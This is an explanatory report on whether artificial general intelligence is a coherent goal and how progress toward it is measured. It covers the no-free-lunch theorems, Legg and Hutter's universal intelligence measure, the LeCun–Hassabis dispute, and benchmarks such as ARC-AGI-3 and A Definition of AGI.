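Agüera y Arcas thinks that language models are already general. But Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, told James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that "there can never be a completely general intelligence." If LeCun is right, a better definition cannot make AGI a coherent goal, because the word "general" describes something impossible.

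### The no-free-lunch theorems

LeCun's main evidence is the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. According to these theorems, no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose a program has to predict whether it will rain on Wednesday from whether it rained on Monday and Tuesday. There are eight possible records of wet and dry days for the three days. One program predicts that Wednesday will be like Tuesday, and another predicts the opposite. If all eight records count equally, each program is right in four of them. No other rule does better, even with longer records, because for every record that fits the rule's prediction there is another with the same earlier days and the opposite last day.

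LeCun concludes that every learning system has to specialise. He and three co-authors also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*).

The usual reply is that the world's problems are not a fair sample of all possible problems. Most possible weather records have no more pattern than a series of coin tosses, but in real weather, wet days tend to follow wet days, so the first program does better than the second. Applying the theorems directly to real life would also lead to absurd conclusions about people, since averaged over all possible problems, a doctor's diagnoses are no better than guesses and a specialist is no better than a generalist.

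The theorems show that a learner needs some assumptions that suit its problems. They do not determine how many real problems one set of assumptions can suit, because that depends on how much structure the problems share.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They answer the no-free-lunch objection by turning this definition into a formula that gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones.

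They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, produces the same four numbers and then 58. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for using Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter measure an environment's complexity, K, by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a very short program can print it. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so they have to choose one, which they call the reference machine. An agent's universal intelligence is then

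Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

By this measure the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, since it fails at everything except chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected reward. No computer could run AIXI or calculate K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but isn't a practical test of it. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score especially well, because much of the human brain is "quite specialised"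 for processing sensory information. LeCun took the same view of human specialisation much later, in his dispute with Hassabis.

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that did not favour any culture or species. They described theirs as objective and "in no way anthropocentric". The weak point in this claim is the reference machine.

### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments. One rewards an agent for repeating its last action, and the other rewards it for switching to a different one. The Repeater always repeats, so it earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The Switcher always switches, so its rewards are reversed.

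On machine A, the shortest program for the repeating environment is 1 bit long, and the shortest for the switching environment is 3 bits. On machine B, which has different built-in commands, the lengths are swapped.

| Agent | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 2⁻¹ × 1 + 2⁻³ × 0 = 0.5 | 2⁻³ × 1 + 2⁻¹ × 0 = 0.125 |
| Switcher | 2⁻¹ × 0 + 2⁻³ × 1 = 0.125 | 2⁻³ × 0 + 2⁻¹ × 1 = 0.5 |

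The Repeater is four times as intelligent as the Switcher on machine A but only a quarter as intelligent on machine B, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They pointed out that any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes complexities by no more than the length of that program. In the example the difference is 2 bits, which changes each weight by a factor of four. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple.

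Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be as large as anyone likes. To make AIXI score badly, they work out what it would do first, then choose a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where that action earns nothing forever and any other first action earns the maximum forever. AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing can come very close to the top score. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

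The choice of machine matters much less for an agent that only makes predictions. A forecaster with strange initial assumptions still sees the next day's weather and can correct them. But an agent that also acts may never collect the evidence it needs. If it starts out convinced that opening a certain door leads to disaster, it will leave the door shut and never learn otherwise. AIXI can get stuck this way, keeping to a mediocre routine if its initial assumptions make every alternative look terrible.

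Defenders of the measure can reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to do so by how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that need only a short program to translate to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

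Leike and Hutter proved that, when all computable environments are included, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. An agent that did would never score lower than the other, whichever machine was used, so the two could be ranked without weights. But if a rival beats an agent in one environment, however foolish the agent, there is another environment that rewards exactly what the agent does and punishes the rival.

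So Legg and Hutter's formula is precise but not neutral. It gives every agent a definite score once somebody has chosen a reference machine, but mathematics does not determine that choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to favor simple ones. These objections are weaker against the original sentence, which mentions only "a wide range of environments" and leaves the range for people to specify.

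### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had complained about the name AGI well before the dispute became public. In a talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called it a misnomer because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized". On a podcast in December 2025 he went further and called general intelligence "complete BS". He argued that people are under the illusion that they are general. They are terrible at chess, for instance, because they cannot remember and search through enough possible moves. Computers could do calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

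Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he thought it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

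LeCun expanded on his side of the argument in a February 2026 paper with Judah Goldfeder and two others. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him. Bats can navigate by echoes, which people do poorly. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

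This is a good answer to the Turing machine argument. A laptop could run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, so that ability does not distinguish a person from a laptop. Running a program is also different from learning one. A clerk can follow the steps of an encryption method but may never work out the method from the encrypted messages. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is stronger because it is about what people have done.

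The paper then says that AI researchers should drop AGI as a goal. It rejects definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent, since human abilities are not general. But this objection depends on taking "general" to mean "without limits". People don't usually use the word that way, since they call a shop a general store even though it doesn't sell everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to beat people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Like Chollet, they would judge progress by how quickly a system picks up new skills. They do not say how to decide which tasks are useful, so their goal depends on value judgements as much as AGI does. It is also at least as ambitious as most definitions of AGI.

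Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building specialists, with one AI to predict how proteins fold and another to do the laundry. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins so well partly because its designers built it for that job. Training one system on several tasks can make it worse at each of them, though they accept that it can also help if the tasks have something in common. Some large models already send different questions to different specialised parts of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as further evidence for specialisation, but a user who can bring any question to the same program would reasonably call it general. GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath also suggests that a broad system can be excellent at a narrow subject, although a specialist might still be cheaper or better.

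LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about the future than their language suggests. LeCun told Manyika there was "no question" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. But he rejects calling that intelligence "general" and the claim that today's methods will reach it soon.

### Is it impossible to learn human-like behaviour from data?

Another argument does not depend on whether people are generally intelligent. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, presented a proof that machines cannot feasibly learn to behave like people from examples of human behaviour.

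In the proof, an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, has unusually good working conditions. She can use any learning method and draw as many examples as she likes from a source of data. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program, below a certain length, that chooses human-like behaviour more often than random guessing would.

This requirement is weak. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 possible responses to a situation are ones a person might give. Guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so Ingenia's program only has to beat 1% by a margin that does not shrink too fast as the situations become more complex. Her method does not have to find such a program every time. According to the theorem, the task is still intractable, meaning the computing time it requires grows too quickly for any realistic computer to handle.

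The proof shows that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve a problem that computer scientists consider intractable. In that problem, a source produces questions with yes-or-no answers, and the challenge is to find out whether some short program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. With a fast method, Ingenia could run it on examples from this source. If the resulting program did noticeably better than guessing, a perfect short program would have to exist, and if it did not, there would be none. So Ingenia cannot have a fast method, given the standard but unproved assumption that such problems have no fast solution.

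The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Guerzhoy objects that the informal argument takes its examples from human behaviour, while the formal proof allows almost any source that a computer could sample efficiently. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. A method could therefore work well on human behaviour but fail on the yes-or-no problem, and the proof would then not hold.

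Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics isn't specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs" and conclude that no machine can feasibly learn to label photographs, although machines learned to do so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

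Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the data to sources that a computer can sample efficiently, and they consider this restriction significant. Guerzhoy answers that it still allows sources unlike any human being, such as one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function. A defender of the theorem could point out that people can do this scrambling with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become much easier if the data include the person's written working. Without it, the task may be hard only because somebody has left out the useful part of the data.

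Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn from every source of this kind, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the sources where learning fails. The no-free-lunch argument has a similar gap, since it draws a conclusion about the problems people face from a result about all possible problems.

Language models predict what people write far better than chance, which also counts against the stronger conclusion. This does not refute the theorem, which is about how computing time grows as situations become more complex. A method can work on today's problems and still take far too long on larger ones. But nobody has shown that matching human behaviour requires solving problems of that size.

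None of this proves that machines *can* learn to do everything people do. Guerzhoy points out that learning systems succeed when their built-in assumptions suit the data. The networks that learned ImageNet, for example, had assumptions that suited photographs. Researchers may never find assumptions that suit human behaviour as a whole. Whether they can depends on facts about people and the world, so no one can settle it with a theorem about arbitrary data.

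### Perfectly general and general enough to matter

A perfectly general system would do well at every possible problem, and LeCun is right that no such system can exist. In one possible world, an agent whose first move is left gets the maximum reward forever, and an agent whose first move is right gets nothing. In a second world, the rewards are reversed. Always making the same first move fails completely in one of these worlds, and tossing a coin fails half the time in both. A faster computer or a better design would not help, because the agent cannot tell which world it is in before it moves.

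But AGI does not have to be perfectly general. OpenAI's charter defines it by the ability to do most economically valuable work, and *A Definition of AGI* defines it by the abilities of a well-educated adult. Both definitions cover a small part of all possible tasks, and people show that a single system can handle much of that part.

Generality in this ordinary sense comes in degrees. Legg and Hutter observe that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it. Kasparov is therefore more general than Deep Blue, even though both can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, which is sceptical about the long-term value of general intelligence, still describes it as an ability to acquire other abilities. People cannot solve every possible problem,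 but the paper notes that they used their general intelligence to settle deserts, tundra and remote islands, all very different from the savannah where they evolved.

A machine with a range of abilities similar to that of humans could matter just as much, whatever people call it. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that AI does not need to be general to be groundbreaking, since humanity is "quite useful" without being general.

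A system is more general than another if it can do everything the other can and more. The comparison is harder when each can do things the other can't. The imagined machine from the start of this report proves theorems but breaks cups, while a good barista may make excellent coffee in any kitchen and know no algebra. To judge which is more general, somebody has to decide how much weight to give to proving theorems and to making coffee.

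## Can progress toward AGI be measured?

AI developers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone who builds a benchmark for general intelligence must choose a limited number of tasks and decide how much each one counts. Critics say designers rarely justify these choices, and that a rising score therefore doesn't show that a machine is becoming more intelligent in general.

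### The museum of everything

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues made the best-known version of this complaint in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. He walks through rooms of oddly assorted objects, opens a last door marked "Everything Else", and steps outside. Raji and colleagues think AI's most influential benchmarks resemble the museum, since each is a small, somewhat arbitrary collection that researchers treat as representative of the whole.

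Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine language tasks. In the version of ImageNet that most researchers used, about 120 of the 1,000 categories were breeds of dog, so the categories were not a representative sample of the visible world. GLUE's tasks include judging whether a film review is favourable and whether two questions mean the same thing. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for particular jobs, but they object to treating a high score as progress toward a general ability. A benchmark used that way lacks construct validity, because nobody has shown that its tasks represent such an ability.

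Every test relies on a sample. A pollster can learn about a whole country from a thousand people, but only by knowing who belongs to the population and choosing among them fairly. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that general intelligence should cover, and benchmark designers often pick tasks that are easy to collect and score. The objection is therefore strongest against benchmarks whose designers never defined the range of tasks to sample from.

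Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare these benchmarks with IQ tests, since both turn performance on a few specific tasks into a ranking. Intelligence researchers look for several kinds of evidence that a test is valid. Its scores should agree with other accepted measures (convergent validity), predict outcomes such as school grades (predictive validity), and carry over to life outside the laboratory (ecological validity). AI researchers have tended to emphasise internal validity, which means that a program does equally well on new examples from the same source as its training data. A program trained on ImageNet can do this and still fail on blurred pictures from a security camera. Even people who think g is only an index can point to a century of data on what IQ scores predict, while AI benchmarks have no comparable record.

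### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* partly answers Raji's complaint by taking its tasks from a theory of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote the paper with 32 others, including Bengio, Marcus and Kevin McGrew, who helped create the model. It gives ten broad abilities a weight of 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. The tasks resemble those in human test batteries, such as repeating a list of digits, retelling a story after a delay or finding a path through a maze.

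| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

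These scores are now out of date. The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026, a month before GPT-6 Astra came out.

Both models scored zero for memory storage, which means that neither could learn something new and keep it, as a person remembers yesterday's conversation. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system deserves much credit for its other abilities. Under equal weights, a machine that earned 90% of the marks for speed and none for memory storage would still get nine points toward AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

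The same test scores would give a very different total under other weights. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's 57% would fall to 44%. Leaving memory storage out would raise it to 63%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to taking a simple average at all. One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero.

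The theory of human abilities can't determine which total is right. McGrew's version has sixteen broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but bases half of its generality score on sensing and movement. On that scale, a program with perfect marks for language and reasoning but no ability to sense or move would score 50%.

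Aguilera Briones credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that a developer can't pass by picking the ones its system is good at. But the definition doesn't settle whether performing when prompted is enough. A machine that solved every problem it was given but never started anything on its own might score 100%.

Tests made for people also work less well on machines that reach the answer differently. A person retells a story from memory, while a language model may still have the full text in its context window, the material it can consult at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, since a long context window won't hold weeks of accumulated experience. An employer might not care how the machine remembers last week's meeting as long as it does. The disagreement is about whether AGI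 should mean having a certain kind of mind, as Hendrycks and colleagues hold, or getting certain results.

Their scale also stops at the level of a proficient person. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on FrontierMath could not add any points. The total measures how closely a machine matches an educated adult across ten areas, but it is a poor measure of how powerful the machine is.

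### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In a simplified form, each task contributes

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

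and the measure averages these contributions over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose Ana and Ben learn an unfamiliar card game and end up equally good at it, but Ana needs five hands and Ben needs five hundred. By Chollet's definition Ana has shown more intelligence, unless she already knew a very similar game.

His ARC-AGI puzzles put the idea into practice. The test-taker sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles in the first version, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, Chollet wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times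 as much computing.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Each of its puzzles was solved by at least two members of the public, but the best competition entry that year scored 24%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses simple video games instead of grids. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished, and an AI system loses marks for using more. This scoring is closer to Chollet's definition than counting solved puzzles, because the number of actions measures how much experience of the game a player needed.

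The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

That software is called a harness. It shows the model the game, passes on the model's moves, and determines what the model can remember. The standard harness discards Astra's private reasoning after every move, so Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

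The effect was largest when Astra did little reasoning before each move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on its "low" setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July. Keeping the reasoning and condensing long conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

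Constantin (2026) credits the better score to the software in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. That goes too far, since the adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as developers report them and the cost. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and it now publishes both scores.

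Using the adapter instead of the standard harness can change which model looks better. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100% with the adapter. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Astra still played the games with impressive efficiency. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is hard to beat because it comes only from people who finished the level. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

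But the comparison covers only the experience Astra gained while playing. Chollet's formula also divides by what the learner already knew, and Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People bring years of experience too, often including other video games. Nobody has a convincing way to measure both kinds of prior experience on the same scale, so the action count tests only part of his definition.

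Developers can also prepare for the type of puzzle without seeing the ones in the test, which is close to what Chollet warned about in 2019. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-3 built on an open model and run on a single graphics card. It scored about 76% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary engineering choices rather than any one breakthrough, so some of the intelligence behind the score was surely the engineers'. On ARC-AGI-2, Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far too few for a useful chatbot, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a general-purpose model, scored 1.9% in ARC Prize's own testing. The two figures come from different sets of puzzles, but the gap is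 wide enough to show that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require breadth.

ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated the warning after Astra's result. It calls the result meaningful progress but points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that the result is impressive but does not prove AGI, and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

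The warning also follows from how ARC Prize builds its tests. It looks for tasks that people can do and current AI can't, then designs a new test when AI catches up. Scores on each version start low because the designers chose tasks that current AI fails. A rise from 0.43% to 99.9% therefore means that machines have closed one gap, but it doesn't measure what fraction of the way to AGI they have come. The method would give a clearer answer if designers searched hard for tasks that were easy for people and hard for machines and could no longer find any. They are still looking, and ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test the invention of new ideas. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

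### A general factor in machines

Other researchers have borrowed Spearman's method instead of designing new tests. They collect the scores of many AI models on existing benchmarks and look for a common factor.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in language models' test scores that was stronger than g, the general factor in human scores. It accounted for 66% of the variance in their sample, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples, and the average correlation between two tests was 0.73. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an earlier study by Ryan Burnell and others (2023) had found three related factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto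 took a related approach in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024). Two papers from 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, again found one dominant factor.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance, largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others (2023) | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | About 80 | 8 | About 80% |
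| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different statistical methods. The highest one also comes from the smallest sample, with five benchmarks that cover only mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. Scores on similar tests will naturally correlate, and Ilić and Gignac suspected that this had inflated their own figure. They called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence" because true AGI should also show itself in spatial tests.

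Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, could produce the pattern without any general ability, much as the passing of time produced a factor in Gould's unrelated figures. If two benchmarks each correlated at 0.85 with compute and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, almost exactly the average that Ilić and Gignac found. The 2023 study by Burnell and others provides some direct evidence for this explanation. Its comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, and larger models usually take more compute to train.

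Shared data and methods could have a similar effect. Developers train similarly designed models on much of the same text and copy one another's successful methods. They also aim at the same popular benchmarks, so a company that tries harder than its rivals may raise its scores on all of those benchmarks together.

The factor is still useful. More compute might have improved only some skills, but it improved translation, programming and mathematics together, and Ruan and colleagues could use this pattern to predict how larger models would perform from the results of smaller ones. But the differences between models can share a cause without each model having a single ability behind all its skills. Extra money can improve a school's choir, football team and exam results, even though the three don't depend on one talent.

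Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has turned the pattern into a single scale. Its Capabilities Index assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then finds the values that best fit the known results:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. If the slope is 0.2, a model ten points above the difficulty should get σ(2), or 88%. The method lets researchers compare models that never took the same tests. On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, about 162, according to Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra reached 169 in September, the highest score of any model at the time.

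The index assumes that one number can describe each model, so it can't be evidence that one number is enough. A rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis rated Astra differently. It gave the model 61 points, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 66, Pixel Magazine reports. The two indices combine different tests, and their results disagree about the best models. This can happen even with a strong general factor, because most of the factor's strength comes from comparing models that are far apart in ability. Almost any test would rank GPT-4 below Astra, but particular strengths and weaknesses matter more among the few best models, which have all had enormous amounts of compute.

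### Have machines already reached human level?

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AI systems had already reached human-level intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* starts from how people judge one another. People talk to a colleague, see what that person can do, and become more confident of their general intelligence as the evidence accumulates, without requiring a definitive test.

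Chen and colleagues sort that evidence into three tiers, as Johnson explains in a summary for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that the best language models had already met the first two, and that demanding the third would exclude nearly all humans. They also deny that a general intelligence has to be superhuman. They accuse sceptics who raise their requirements after every success of holding a dogma instead of a scientific theory.

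Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that benchmark success does not entail general intelligence, because benchmarks test specific abilities under controlled conditions. This objection applies particularly to the argument in *Nature*. An olympiad medal is good evidence of wider ability in a teenager but, as with IQ scores, the same inference may not hold for a machine. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives reason for caution, reporting that in the spring AI agents still failed about one attempt in three on its tests and robots struggled in surroundings not arranged for them.

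The charge of dogma is fair against someone who announces a test of AGI and drops it once a machine passes. It does not apply to ARC Prize, which said beforehand that passing its test would not prove that a system is AGI.

After the launch of Astra, AGI Society compared the model with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game to Wozniak's coffee test. It concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Astra's results were strong in several areas but very uneven. Besides the near-perfect score on FrontierMath, OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the other proposed tests, including the imitation game, for which AGI Society had to use results from earlier GPT models.

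AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, would be a good candidate for Chen and colleagues' third tier, but a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The same caution applies to different set-ups of one model. OpenAI notes in its account of ARC-AGI-3 that tests rarely measure a model in isolation, so a claim that "Astra" is generally intelligent should specify which tools and memory "Astra" includes.

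### Does breadth point to a single property?

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. They call the view that even humans lack it coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. They therefore don't answer the critics who deny that "intelligence" names a single property. Their argument does support a claim about range. One program can now write software, answer questions about law and medicine, solve research-level mathematics and learn an unfamiliar game, whether these successes depend on one ability or many.

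Critics can also point to models that score similarly on some tests but very differently on a related one, which would be surprising if the tests measured a single property. The stated goal of the ARC-AGI series is to measure the gap between current AI and AGI. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%. Differences in harness may explain some of this difference, but its size would be hard to predict from the first two results.

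The best evidence on the other side is how Astra played. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules, recorded them in a shorthand it invented, and used them to plan. When it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game and checked their predictions against what happened. Working out, recording and testing rules would help with many kinds of problem, much as Kovacs and Conway think attention and working memory help people with many kinds of test. If researchers could weaken this process inside a model and its mathematics, programming and game-playing all got worse, they would have found something general in that model. If only its game-playing got worse, the critics' view would look better. Neither correlations between finished models nor another record score can show which would happen.

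## Is AGI a marketing term?

No accepted test can settle whether a system is AGI, so a company that promises or announces AGI runs little risk of anyone proving it wrong. Critics think this makes the term useful to AI companies. Hanna and Bender call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and they think the term helps companies raise money and escape accountability.

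### How a vague goal could attract money

In January 2025 President Donald Trump presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and other partners to build enormous data centres in the United States. SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, told reporters that AGI was "coming very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. Hanna and Bender open their essay with Son's speech. Investors can estimate the value of a data centre that will only run chatbots from what people pay for chatbots, but hardly any price seems too high for one that will produce a machine that can do almost anything.

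The promise of AGI also changes how people see existing products. According to Hanna and Bender, it suggests that a program good at predicting words will go on to do science by itself or repair public services. Salvaggio (2025) adds in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* that a company can present nearly any improvement as a step towards AGI because nobody has specified what AGI is.

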